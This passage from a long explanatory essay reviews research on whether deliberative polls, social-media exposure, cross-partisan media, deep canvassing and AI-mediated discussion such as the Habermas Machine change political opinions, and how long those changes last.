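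That may be part of the answer, but the groups also differed before the deliberation. Among those who answered the October survey, the control group had started 0.36 points further to the right on the policy score than the deliberators, a larger difference than the average change over the weekend. The deliberators also included more graduates and fewer white voters. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* shows that these differences stayed about the same from one survey to the next, so the gap in voting did not appear because Republicans dropped out of one group faster than the other, but some of the gap probably existed before the Dallas weekend.

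To allow for this, the researchers used the control group to build a model that predicted people's votes from their 2019 answers, including their party, policy opinions and feelings about both candidates. The model predicted most deliberators' votes well, but those in the middle of the policy scale, especially people without degrees, were more likely to choose Biden than it predicted. That difference is better evidence of a real effect than the 28.2-point gap.

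Biden's support was 15 percentage points higher among deliberators than in the control group, but changes in their policy views during the weekend may explain only a small part of that gap. The researchers estimate that these changes made people about two points more likely to intend to vote for Biden, or six points in the middle group. Paying attention to the campaign, feeling worth listening to and knowing more about politics affected whether people intended to vote, but had no significant effect on whom they chose.

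### Three months later

In June 2023, another national sample of American voters met online to discuss changes to elections and government, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of America in One Room*. They talked by video with an automated moderator, rather than in a hotel. The organizers surveyed the participants and a control group again about three months later and published the results in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*.

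More of the change lasted this time. Support for letting people with felony convictions vote after they leave prison rose from 50% to 65% during the event and was 58% three months later. Among Republicans, it rose from 35% to 57% and then fell to 48%. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at polling stations and vote counts rose from 49% to 72% and then fell to 59%. Support for ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries, where voters put the candidates in order, rose from 44% to 53% and then fell to 49%. Support for checking a random sample of ballots after each election rose from 57% to 64% and stayed there.

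On these four questions, between 43% and 100% of the original shift remained. These figures probably overstate how well the changes lasted in general, because the summary includes only changes in policy opinions that still differed significantly from those in the control group. Even so, several changes lasted a few months after the event.

The two follow-ups differ in too many ways to show why more change survived in 2023. The second came after three months rather than ten, and it did not fall in the middle of a presidential election campaign. The subject may also have mattered, since most people have heard about immigration for years and have an old opinion to return to, but few have thought much about how states should audit ballots. If familiarity is the reason, a change of mind about compulsory voting might last longer in a country that has never debated it than in one that has argued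 about it for decades.

### Information or discussion

In a deliberative poll, participants read briefing materials, hear from experts, talk with each other and know they were chosen to take part. If the briefing materials cause most of the change in opinion, a government could mail them to everyone instead of holding meetings.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, used an experiment inside a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, to separate the effect of discussion from that of the poll's other parts. The 133 participants considered whether to expand the local airport and whether neighbouring towns should share tax revenue. A random half discussed revenue-sharing first and the airport second, and the other half did the reverse. After the first session, everyone had received the same invitation and briefing materials, but each half had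 discussed only one subject, so any difference between the halves at that point came from the discussions.

*Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary of the experiment by the research network J-PAL, concludes that the discussions produced most of the change in opinions on revenue-sharing. They had less effect on opinions about the airport, probably because local people had already heard and talked a lot about it. Other deliberative polls have also produced larger changes on less prominent issues.

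A much bigger experiment in Tanzania included people who received information but did not deliberate. The country had to decide how to use the revenue from newly discovered natural gas. The researchers invited 400 people from a national sample of 2,000 to a two-day event with educational videos, small-group discussions and questions to experts, according to the International Growth Centre's *Can deliberative democracy cure Tanzania's resource curse?* Deliberation increased support for independent oversight of gas revenues, limits on government borrowing, and selling gas abroad instead of subsidizing fuel at home. It also strengthened the public's existing wish to spend the money quickly, so participants did not simply adopt the cautious views an economist might have wanted.

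Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017) found that information alone had no significant effect (*How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*). Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) looked for signs that facilitators or other group members had swayed people and found none (*Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*).

Together, the two experiments suggest that facts alone rarely change people's minds. Facts could still have an effect when people discuss the subject. Anna might ignore a leaflet saying that turnout rises when voting is compulsory, then remember that claim when someone in her group asks whether fines would hurt poor people. Expecting a discussion may also make people read about the subject more carefully.

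### Does deliberation make people reconsider?

Two groups can show the same average shift for different reasons. Everyone may have drifted together, or some people may have changed sides while others stayed put. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measure the difference with what they call opinion mixing. They take every possible pair of participants and check whether the person who was more favourable before the discussion is still the more favourable one afterwards. Kendall's τ, a standard measure of rank correlation, summarizes the result:

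τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara rate compulsory voting at 8, 6 and 3. If a discussion lowers each rating by two points, their order stays the same and τ is 1. If it lowers only Anna's rating, from 8 to 5, she drops below Ben. Two of the three pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. A lower τ means that more pairs have changed order.

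Goyal and colleagues used two deliberative polls that Stanford ran online with Meta. The 2022 poll asked 6,342 participants in 32 countries about bullying and safety in virtual worlds, and the 2023 poll asked 1,529 participants about generative AI. Opinions mixed more among deliberators than in the control group on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023.

The difference was consistent but small. In 2022, the median τ was 0.248 among deliberators and 0.296 in the control group. In a typical question, about 62% of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 65% among people who only answered the survey twice. The corresponding figures in 2023 were 66% and 69%. Most of the reshuffling would have happened without deliberation. Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra reshuffling as a sign that people reconsidered their positions. This is plausible, but discussion could produce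 the same result by making people less certain and their answers more erratic. A third survey would help distinguish these explanations.

They also examined what people said at a 2021 event, where 617 participants from American colleges discussed political reform, climate policy and economic policy in 116 small groups. A language model rated 6,232 statements on whether each supported the proposal, whether it backed up its point with examples or anecdotes, and whether it introduced something new.

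Groups' opinions moved in the direction of what their members said. Each statement about a proposal was scored 0 if it opposed the proposal, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it supported it. When a group's average score was one point higher, its opinion of the proposal rose by an extra 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The link was weaker, at 1.2 points, among people who had said nothing about the proposal. It was stronger in groups that gave more examples, while new ideas made no detectable difference.

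This event had no control group, and the researchers did not assign groups to hear better or worse arguments, so the link may not be causal. People who had changed their minds while reading the briefing would also have spoken in favour of their new position. A moving but unusual story about a voter who received a fine would also score well on this measure, although including an anecdote does not necessarily make a statement well reasoned.

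### When discussion makes groups more extreme

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion often makes people more extreme. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), he writes that many experiments have found that a group leaning one way before a discussion tends to lean further that way afterwards.

There are two main explanations. One is that the group hears an unbalanced set of arguments. Suppose six people who lean towards compulsory voting each know two arguments for it and one against, and no two people know the same argument. If everyone shares what they know, each person hears ten new arguments in favour and five against. The other is social comparison, in which people who want a group's approval adjust their opinions to fit in.

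In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs met separately. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative, so discussion pushed the two cities further apart.

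Deliberative polls don't usually have this effect. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 21 of them, which gave 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. They put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated group polarization as:

P = (average after − average before) × S

S is 1 if the group began above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it began below. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has a P of 0.1, so it has polarized. One that goes from 0.3 to 0.4 has a P of −0.1, so it has moderated. Luskin and colleagues found a slight tendency towards moderation, and no routine or strong polarization. They also found that groups did not routinely move towards the opinions of their male, richer or better-educated members.

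Sunstein had already accepted in a 2000 article that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize, and he attributed this to their unusual setting. Fishkin's groups differ from Colorado's in that random assignment mixes people with different views, the materials and moderators cover both sides, and private questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform. These features usually come together, so the comparison does not show which matters most. Fishkin also co-wrote the reply, so a test by researchers with no stake in the method would be more persuasive.

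Group polarization and party polarization can also move in opposite directions. In a Dallas group with equal numbers of typical Democrats and Republicans, the average rating of the Trans-Pacific Partnership would have risen from 5.7 to about 7.4. This counts as group polarization because the average moved towards the nearer end of the scale, yet the gap between the parties shrank. Such differences in definition may explain some of the disagreement in this field. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarization, which found that about as many reported an increase in polarization as a decrease.

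Discussion can also leave people further apart without splitting them into camps. Goyal and colleagues found that opinions became more spread out on 39% of the questions in the 2022 poll and 9% in the 2023 poll, while opinions in the control groups nearly always moved slightly closer together. So even well-organized deliberation doesn't reliably produce agreement.

### Deciding without agreeing

A group may not need to agree on the answer to be able to choose one. Arrow's example of A, B and C showed how majority voting can go round in circles. Here is the same problem with three versions of the law on voting:

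| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Compulsory, no fines | Voluntary | Compulsory, with fines |
| Ben | Voluntary | Compulsory, with fines | Compulsory, no fines |
| Cara | Compulsory, with fines | Compulsory, no fines | Voluntary |

A law without fines beats the voluntary system, the voluntary system beats a law with fines, and a law with fines beats a law without fines, each by two votes to one. Because this is a majority cycle, the winner of a series of votes would depend on which options the group compared first.

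Cycles cannot happen if an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be put in one order, the same for everyone, so that each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. The obvious order here is voluntary voting, a law without fines, then a law with fines. Anna's favourite is in the middle, and Cara's is at one end with her second choice next to it, so both rankings fit. Ben's does not, because he puts the middle option last. He thinks a law that nobody enforces combines the drawbacks of the other two options. No other order works either, because one option has to be in the middle and each option is somebody's last choice.

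Suppose the discussion persuades Ben that a law without fines would at least leave people free to stay at home. He still wants voluntary voting most, but now puts the law without fines second. Anna and Cara prefer that law to voluntary voting, and Anna and Ben prefer it to the law with fines, so it beats each alternative by two votes to one, although the three still have different first choices. When preferences are single-peaked, the favourite of the person in the middle of the line always wins in this way.

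John Dryzek and Christian List argued in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2003) that discussion can make such results more likely. People who talk an issue through may come to agree on what it is about, such as how far the state should go to make people vote, even if they disagree on the answer. This kind of agreement, a form of meta-consensus, is much easier to reach than agreement on the policy.

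List, Luskin and colleagues tested the idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using rankings from several deliberative polls. For each set of options, they found the arrangement along a line that fitted the most participants' rankings, and measured the share it fitted. That share generally rose after deliberation, and it rose more on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. People did not generally come to agree more about which option was best, so greater agreement can't explain the result.

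A shared way of seeing an issue is not always an improvement. If the briefing materials or the moderator present compulsory voting only as a question of enforcement, people's views may line up along that dimension, and they may forget that some of them cared about the cost or about religious objections. The group would then find it easier to choose because it had left those concerns out.

The 2013 study compared rankings before and after the events, so it doesn't show how long the new structure lasts. If Ben returns to his old ranking once he's home, the cycle comes back, even though Anna's and Cara's rankings haven't changed.

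## Does meeting opposing views change minds without organized deliberation?

Few people ever attend a deliberative poll. Most people meet opposing views on television, in a social media feed or from a stranger at the door, usually without balanced briefing materials or a moderator. Some deliberation tools work in a similar way. For example, voting on strangers' comments in Polis is closer to scrolling through a feed than to spending a weekend deliberating in person.

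### Opposing voices on Twitter and Facebook

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that began in October 2017 with a survey of 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them in advance what it would post. Every day the account reposted 24 messages from politicians, commentators and organizations on the other political side. Before and after, everyone answered ten policy questions, which the researchers combined into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

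Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which could easily be chance. Bail and colleagues estimated a shift of 0.60 points among the 53 Republicans who correctly answered every weekly quiz about the posts. But that figure seems to come largely from attributing the whole group's shift to these few people, so 0.12 is the safer estimate.

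The researchers could not establish why Republicans reacted this way. The politicians and commentators were more extreme than ordinary voters, so people may have been reacting more to who was speaking than to the arguments. Seeing more political content of any kind might have had the same effect. The last survey came at the end of the month, so the study did not measure how long the shift lasted.

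*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) reports a different result from an experiment with news outlets. In early 2018, Levy recruited more than 37,000 Facebook users and randomly assigned them to three groups. He invited one group to follow up to four liberal outlets and another to follow up to four conservative outlets, while the third received no invitation. About half of those invited followed at least one outlet, according to Levy's 2020 presentation of the study. Participants then used Facebook as usual, and 17,635 of them answered a second survey about two months later.

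Being offered opposing rather than like-minded outlets had no detectable effect on people's answers to 20 questions about issues in the news. It did reduce the gap between their warmth towards their own party and the other one, by 0.58 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100. Both groups were offered news, so part of this difference may have come from like-minded outlets making people more hostile. In *The Facebook filter bubble* (American Economic Association, 2021), Levy suggests that people came to understand the other side's arguments better, though if so, they did not accept them.

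### When the platform changes the feed

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to study 23,377 users for three months during the 2020 presidential election. For a random half, they cut the share of content from like-minded friends, pages and groups from 54% to 36%. The share from opposing sources rose from 21% to 28%, and content from sources with no clear leaning made up the rest of the difference.

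The change had no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including positions on issues, opinions of the candidates and dislike of the other party. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is a strong result for such a large change. But only about 7% of what the typical American user saw on Facebook was about politics, so a large change to someone's feed may be only a small change to the political information they get.

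Another of the Meta experiments, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), moved users from the normal feed to one that showed the newest posts first. A third removed posts that other users had reshared. Neither changed political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, gives a reason to be careful with these results. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before. Switching these users to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on their political opinions, as on Facebook.

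Switching on the algorithmic feed for the others did have an effect. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalty and feelings towards the two parties did not change.

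The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and users began to follow some of these activists. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they would have continued to see posts from many of the same people. This could explain why removing an algorithm does not undo its influence. But Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out that people who had chosen the chronological feed already differed from those who had not. Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed, so this was not mainly a case of people meeting opposing views.

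The tone of political posts can also affect how people feel about their opponents. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model in the summer of 2024 to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules. They then used a browser extension to rearrange users' feeds for a week. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group. People who saw more of these posts from their own side felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers measured these feelings among 1,256 people the day after the experiment and did not test whether policy opinions changed.

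Encouraging people to talk online may not be enough to change what they think. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* reports that attempts to improve discussions on Reddit produced no significant differences in hostility between parties, political trust or how much people thought they knew. This is a weak test of persuasion because the researchers were trying to change who took part and how they behaved.

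### Watching the other side's news

Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, tested much more exposure to opposing views. They found 763 regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News who were willing to watch something else for at least an hour a week. For almost four weeks in September 2020, they paid 304 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN, a more liberal channel, during the evening hours when they normally watched Fox. They used weekly quizzes to check that people were watching. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that the paid viewers averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

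Afterwards, the CNN group was six points more likely than the others to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. They were also seven points more likely to support voting by post and had a lower opinion of Trump. They did not change parties, and their attitudes to race, climate change and policing stayed about the same.

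Broockman and Kalla's explanation is that partisan channels leave out facts that embarrass their own side. Fox had barely covered how high American infection rates were compared with those in other countries, so CNN's coverage gave Fox viewers new information. They could change their view of Trump's handling of the pandemic and remain conservative.

### Talking to a stranger

People can answer back in a conversation, unlike when they watch television. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls. In their first study, 478 people described their perfect day to each other. Those who knew that their partner supported the other party felt much warmer towards its supporters afterwards than those who did not know, but the difference had gone three months later.

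In a second study, some pairs instead discussed what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other, which had almost no effect on hostility. This is discouraging for deliberation, which has to address disagreement. But the participants in Dallas argued about immigration and taxes all weekend and came to like each other's parties more, so discussing disagreements may work better with moderators and more time.

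Deep canvassing shows that even a short conversation can have a lasting effect on people's views of a contentious subject. Canvassers knock on doors unannounced and ask residents for their view of a policy and the considerations on each side. They listen without criticizing, tell a relevant personal story and ask for one in return. In a 2016 study of 501 people in South Florida by Broockman and Kalla, these conversations produced a lasting reduction in prejudice against transgender people.

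Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, then tested whether the stories and the listening mattered. Their three experiments covered 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first, about unauthorized immigrants, some canvassers only gave arguments, while others added an exchange of stories, without judging the voters. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. Voters who also exchanged stories became less prejudiced and more favourable to policies that help immigrants, and the change lasted at least four months.

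Kalla and Broockman think people resist arguments because giving in means admitting a mistake, while a story is harder to rebut and a sympathetic listener makes changing one's mind less embarrassing. The experiment supports combining stories with sympathetic listening but doesn't show which psychological process was at work. The other two experiments, on attitudes toward transgender people, found that the method also worked by phone and with a video of someone else's story. Later field tests in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman 2023) supported letting people hear the perspective of the group in question.

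The effects were small. In the experiment on immigrants, people moved by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the exact middle of public opinion past about 3% of the population. For some outcomes, the Facebook experiment could not have ruled out an effect of that size, though most of its estimates were much closer to zero.

Deep canvassing is also a form of campaigning. The canvassers worked with organizations that wanted more support for immigrants and transgender people, and they told stories chosen to encourage it. An AI mediator could listen without judging, but if it offered moving stories for only one side of the debate on compulsory voting, it would be campaigning too. The same concern applies to chatbots that try to persuade people.

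### Moving together without moving closer

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that people on opposite sides usually respond to the same information in the same direction and by similar, small amounts. This contradicts the common idea that partisans accept only what suits them. It also means that both sides can be persuaded without coming closer to agreement.

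Suppose a town has 100 supporters of each of two parties. Seventy supporters of the first party and 26 of the second favour compulsory voting. Everyone then reads good evidence that it would raise turnout among young people, and four more people in each party come to favour it.

| | First party | Second party | Gap | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 26% | 44 points | 48% |
| After | 74% | 30% | 44 points | 52% |

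The parties are as far apart as before, but support for the law has grown from a minority to a majority. A researcher who measured only polarization would conclude that the evidence had no effect. A consensus-seeking system might also miss the change, because it looks for statements that both sides support, and 70% of the second party still oppose the law.

People who respond to information in the same way can also come to disagree more if they receive different information. If the first party reads the evidence on turnout and the second reads only about the cost of collecting fines, support might rise to 74% in the first and fall to 22% in the second. The gap would then widen to 52 points. This is close to what Broockman and Kalla think happens to the audiences of Fox and CNN.

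The evidence that different groups move in the same direction by similar amounts is good but mixed. Nyhan and colleagues describe differences between subgroups as rare in persuasion studies, and none of the 272 subgroup effects they tested was significant. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. But the X algorithm seems to have moved mostly people who were already open to conservative messages, though Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to compare the groups reliably. In Dallas, members of both parties often moved in the same direction but by different amounts, which narrowed the gap between them.

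### Does exposure backfire?

A message backfires if it pushes people further from the position it supports. Earlier experiments reported this when researchers corrected factual errors, such as the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Bail and colleagues acknowledge that two later studies failed to replicate those findings. Those failures do not refute their own experiment, which exposed people to a month of messages from political opponents rather than correcting factual errors.

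The backlash in the Twitter experiment remains an isolated result. Levy also gave people weeks of news from the other side, and their opinions did not move away from it. Fox viewers had much more reason to reject CNN than most people have to reject a stranger's post, yet they moved towards its coverage. The difference between the parties in the Twitter experiment is also only borderline statistically significant, which weakens the claim that Republicans are especially likely to react this way.

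Backfire probably happens in some settings, but it seems to be the exception. A feed of short messages from opposing politicians could plausibly cause it, because such messages often attack the reader's side. This is a guess, since no experiment here compared hostile and friendly versions of the same opposing argument. In a deliberation tool, showing people opposing opinions is more likely to change nothing than to backfire. Tessler and colleagues tested the effect of exposure alone by including a group who read one another's opinions but not the Habermas Machine's statements.

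The best evidence on what makes exposure work comes from the canvassing experiment on immigration, because Kalla and Broockman kept the arguments the same and varied only the stories and the listening. Comparisons between experiments are weaker evidence, since the subject, the people and the amount of exposure all differed, but they suggest that new information on a specific question is more likely to change an opinion than a slightly different mix of familiar sources. CNN gave its new viewers hours of facts they had not heard, while the Facebook experiment mostly replaced friends' posts with other posts that had little to do with politics.

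The University of St.Gallen's summary of the X experiment suggests that views on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. The Fox viewers followed the same pattern.

### How quickly the effects fade

Two months after the CNN experiment ended, most of the viewers had gone back to Fox, and Lempinen reports that their opinions had also returned to what they had been. But Joshua Kalla told Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive. On a question that splits people evenly, a simple comparison of 304 people with 459 has a margin of error of about seven points. Adjusting for earlier answers narrows the margin, but a remaining effect of two points would still be easy to miss.

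People may return to their old opinions because they forget what they learned, or because they start hearing the other side again. Broockman and Kalla favour the second explanation for Fox viewers, whose usual channel constantly reinforces their beliefs. In the X experiment, repeated exposure seems to have sustained the change in opinion instead, since users who had followed new accounts kept receiving posts from them. But Gauthier and colleagues inferred that the effect would last and did not measure it months later. Their final survey took place while people were still using their assigned feeds.

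Long exposure to a single message doesn't guarantee a lasting change in attitudes. *Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last* followed readers of *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a book about how food is produced, and found that only some of their new attitudes lasted a year.

A change can also last without continued exposure. The voters who talked briefly with canvassers about immigrants went back to their usual news and friends, and part of the effect was still there four months later. Santoro and Broockman suggest that the effects of conversations between untrained strangers fade because these conversations rarely make people think hard about new information. Canvassers ask people to explain their views and connect the issue to their own lives, which may give people reasons they can remember later. No experiment has yet isolated that part of the method and followed people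 long enough to confirm this.

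## How far do opinions move when an AI mediates the discussion?

Reading opposing views usually changes people's opinions little, while a weekend of moderated discussion can change them a lot. The Habermas Machine experiments fall between the two. Participants never met or spoke to one another, but they judged and criticized a statement written to represent all of them, then judged a revised version. Tessler and colleagues measured how this affected participants' opinions. Other researchers have used AI to run live discussions, to question people beforehand, or to add views the group hasn't raised.

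### Counting sides in a group of five

Each session lasted about an hour and covered three questions. Immediately before and after it, participants rated how far they agreed with positions such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues then calculated a group agreement index:

group agreement = difference between the % who agree and the % who disagree

A group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. A group that splits three to two scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100.

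The main experiments involved 1,692 people in three samples. The index rose by 8.6 points in the first sample, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third, an average of about eight. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first sample and by similar amounts in the other two.

An eight-point rise can come from a small number of people changing their minds. If one person in the minority of a three-to-two group joins the majority, the index rises from 20 to 60. One such switch in every five groups, or one person in 25, would raise the average by eight points. More people may have changed sides, since switches in opposite directions can cancel out.

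The index also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Anna could go from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree" without changing the index. When asked directly about each question, participants said their view had not changed in 60.3% of cases, had moved closer to the group's in 30.1%, and had changed in some other way in 4.6%.

*habermas machine*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong, describes a session about compulsory voting. Four of the five participants came to agree that the government should not fine people who don't vote, while the fifth still dissented. The machine had suggested that the government could encourage turnout without compulsion, which none of the participants had proposed. It is hard to say whether the machine found a view the participants already shared or gave them a new one.

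### Was it the mediation?

To test whether people had moved closer simply because they learned what the others thought, Tessler and colleagues had 372 people in 75 groups read and rate one another's opinions, with no group statement. These groups did not converge. Their index fell by half a point, which could easily be chance, and their difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant.

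This result also makes random wavering an unlikely explanation for the convergence. People who only read opinions should have wavered too, but their groups did not converge.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the group statement, because people in the reading groups also skipped the critiques, and writing a critique might itself make someone reconsider. A further experiment, also without critiques, suggests that they are not essential. Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, who was trained and promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, but opinions converged by a similar amount when the human's statement won.

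That last finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and everyone in the experiment also saw one of the machine's statements. Still, it suggests that mediation in general produced the convergence, rather than anything specific to AI. The human mediators were amateurs, so the experiment does not show how the machine would compare with a professional.

Participants who liked the final statement more were also more influenced by the other members' initial positions. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement helps people shift their perspective. But the causation could be reversed, because someone who has moved toward the group's view will probably like a statement that expresses it.

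### A pull towards the majority

About 77% of the discussions began with some disagreement. The initial majority gained members in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the sample, and the initial minority did so in 20% to 26%.

If opinions had only wavered at random, with everyone equally likely to switch sides, majorities would have tended to shrink rather than grow. In a group split four to one, four people could leave the majority and only one could join it. Something in the procedure must therefore have drawn people towards the larger side.

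Tessler and colleagues checked whether people's opinions changed because they had seen too many statements that favoured the majority. They used a language model to place each statement on a scale between the two sides, and found no relationship between the share that leaned towards the majority and the change in people's opinions. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, but a participant could still have worked out from a single fair statement that most of the group disagreed with her.

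The pattern resembles the group polarization that Sunstein described, which deliberative polls do not usually produce. Those polls provide balanced briefing materials and expert witnesses, whereas the Habermas Machine's participants had only one another's arguments, as summarized by the machine. In most groups, the larger side would have supplied more of those arguments. These conditions may explain the difference, although nobody has tested whether briefing materials would prevent the pattern.

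### Two hundred people and nine questions

In April and May 2023, Tessler and colleagues held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. It met for three weekly sessions. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether opinions moved in the same direction in groups that had no contact with one another.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
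|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the prison population | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence of a shift is strong only for prisons and asylum. Opinions on Brexit did not move at all. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but this could be chance. There was no clear shift on the retirement age or the value of the internet.

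These are large changes for a procedure that gave people no new information from experts. They also don't consistently favor one political side, since support rose both for admitting more asylum seekers and for national pride. Britons had been arguing about Brexit for years, so many participants would have had firm views on it. This fits the pattern in deliberative polls, where opinions tend to change more on less familiar issues.

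If the machine had a political bias, it could have pushed all the groups in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how far its statements leaned towards a position and how many people adopted it. But the estimated link was positive and based on a modest number of group discussions, so a small bias could have gone undetected. The assembly also had no control group answering the same questions without deliberating.

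### Nobody has checked whether it lasts

Tessler and colleagues measured opinions at the end of the session and reported no later survey in their article. Nobody seems to have published one since. In their 2026 paper on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues treat it as an open question whether people need to build relationships with one another to accept a proposal in the long term.

Because the assembly met weekly, it would have been easy to repeat the first week's questions in the third and see how much of the change in opinion remained. That wasn't done, so we don't know whether the 12-point rise in support for asylum seekers lasted until the next session.

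Other research suggests that much of the change would fade. About 30% of the shift on immigration in Dallas remained after ten months. If the same share of the rise in the British assembly had lasted, support would have ended about four points above where it started, instead of 12. This is only an illustration, because the two events had little in common apart from the subject.

Changes of opinion after a one-on-one conversation with a chatbot also fade, though by very different amounts in different studies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, while in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. But those chatbots were trying to persuade people of a particular position, which an AI mediator is not supposed to do.

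### When AI runs the meeting

The longest follow-up of a discussion led by AI comes from a deliberative poll on climate and energy in September 2021, in which 962 Americans met in 104 small video groups on Stanford's online platform. A second sample of 661 people answered the same questionnaires without deliberating. The platform queues speakers, gives each one 45 seconds, encourages quiet members to talk and intervenes when someone is abusive. Before the group moves on from a proposal, the platform asks members whether they have covered the arguments for and against it.

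Unlike the Habermas Machine, the platform manages a conversation in which participants talk directly to one another, and it does not draft a common position. Participants also received balanced briefing materials and heard from experts, as in other deliberative polls.

Opinions changed significantly on 66 of the 72 policy questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. On many of them, Republican support rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power. The researchers singled out 27 questions on which at least 15% of each party began at opposite ends of the scale. On 22 of these, the deliberators' opinions changed significantly compared with the control group's.

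The results show that opinions can change a lot without human moderators, but the software may not be the cause. The control group had no discussion, so the comparison can't separate the software's effect from those of the briefing, the experts and the conversation. According to Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper, participants have rated discussions on this platform about as highly as those with human moderators.

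The researchers surveyed both samples again in October 2022, shortly before the congressional elections. They mainly analyzed how people planned to vote and why, so the results don't show how many of the new policy opinions lasted. Among people who had deliberated, those who said climate was important to their vote were much more likely to want the Democrats to control Congress, while the control group showed hardly any such link. For crime, which the deliberation groups had not discussed, the link was about the same in both samples.

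This suggests the event had some effect a year later, perhaps by encouraging people to connect their views on climate with their vote. But deliberation may also have changed who thought climate was important. If so, people in the two samples who gave the same answer in 2022 might have differed from the start. Taking part had no clear overall effect on which party people wanted to win.

The 2023 deliberative poll on elections and government provides more direct evidence. It also used an automated moderator, and several changes of opinion partly lasted for three months. But its participants had received balanced information and talked to one another, so their results are a poor guide to how long changes would last after a session with the Habermas Machine.

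### Reconsidering before the discussion

An AI can also intervene before people meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested part of Revel and Pénigaud's proposal for "AI reflectors", and Revel was one of the researchers. The analysis covers 1,173 Americans, who discussed one of three policies in groups of three: work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by the police, or ending federal funding for public broadcasters.

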